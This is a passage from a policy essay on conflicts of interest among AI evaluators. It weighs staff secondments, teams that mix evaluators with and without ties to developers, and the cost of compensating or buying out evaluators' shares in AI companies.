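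Secondments, in which an employer lends a person for a fixed time, could extend that summer to a year. The UK institute could also lend a few of its technical staff to an embedded team. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities and some nonprofits lend people to federal agencies, where section 208 applies to them as it does to other officials. But a loan doesn't increase the number of experts, and it may leave the lender short of staff. The person also remains tied to the lender. An engineer on loan from a developer would have excellent knowledge but would still draw a salary from the company and probably hold shares in it, a worse conflict of interest than that of someone who has resigned.

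The same pool of evaluators can form more teams if some members are allowed to have ties. Suppose the broadest ban leaves 47 of the 100 without a tie. If all six members of a team must be free of ties, those 47 can form seven teams. If each team needs only four such people, including its leader, and may add two with ties in limited roles, they can form eleven. Those two might have ties to other developers, or work on one narrow task, as in the subcontracting that Brundage and colleagues propose. The SEC made a similar choice in 2000, when it stopped applying the share ban to partners who had no influence over an audit.

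An evaluation team of six in which four members have no ties also comes close to the Institute of Medicine's "substantial majority". But committee members each have one vote, whereas the two evaluators with ties may be the only ones who understand the system. The other four offer little protection if they have to take those two at their word, so it is better if at least one of the four knows enough to argue with them.

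### Paying people to give up shares

An evaluation organization could also try to get shareholders to give up their shares. Barnes sold her OpenAI equity at her own expense, but organizations can't count on the dozens of people the field needs to do the same, and some former employees would want compensation.

Compensation for evaluators who sell their shares would depend on what they lose. In the earlier example, someone with $3 million of shares lost about $275,000 by paying her tax now instead of in ten years, so compensating 30 such people would cost roughly $8 million. METR could afford this from its new commitments, although a donor might be reluctant to give $275,000 to a millionaire. Also compensating them for future rises in the share price would recreate the conflict, because their payment would grow with the price.

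For private shares, a fund could buy out the holders. If 30 people each held $1.2 million in shares, buying them out would cost $36 million. The fund would get most of that back when it sold the shares, but it could lose $12 million if the price fell by a third, about as far as Anthropic's did within a week of listing. The buyer must not be the evaluator, because the evaluator would then own the shares itself. Nor must it be the developer, for the same reason that a special buyback is suspect. The developer could also refuse to allow the transfer.

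A lock-up would normally forbid that kind of transfer too, so the researcher could not give up her remaining Anthropic shares before the scheduled dates, even if she were offered a bonus.
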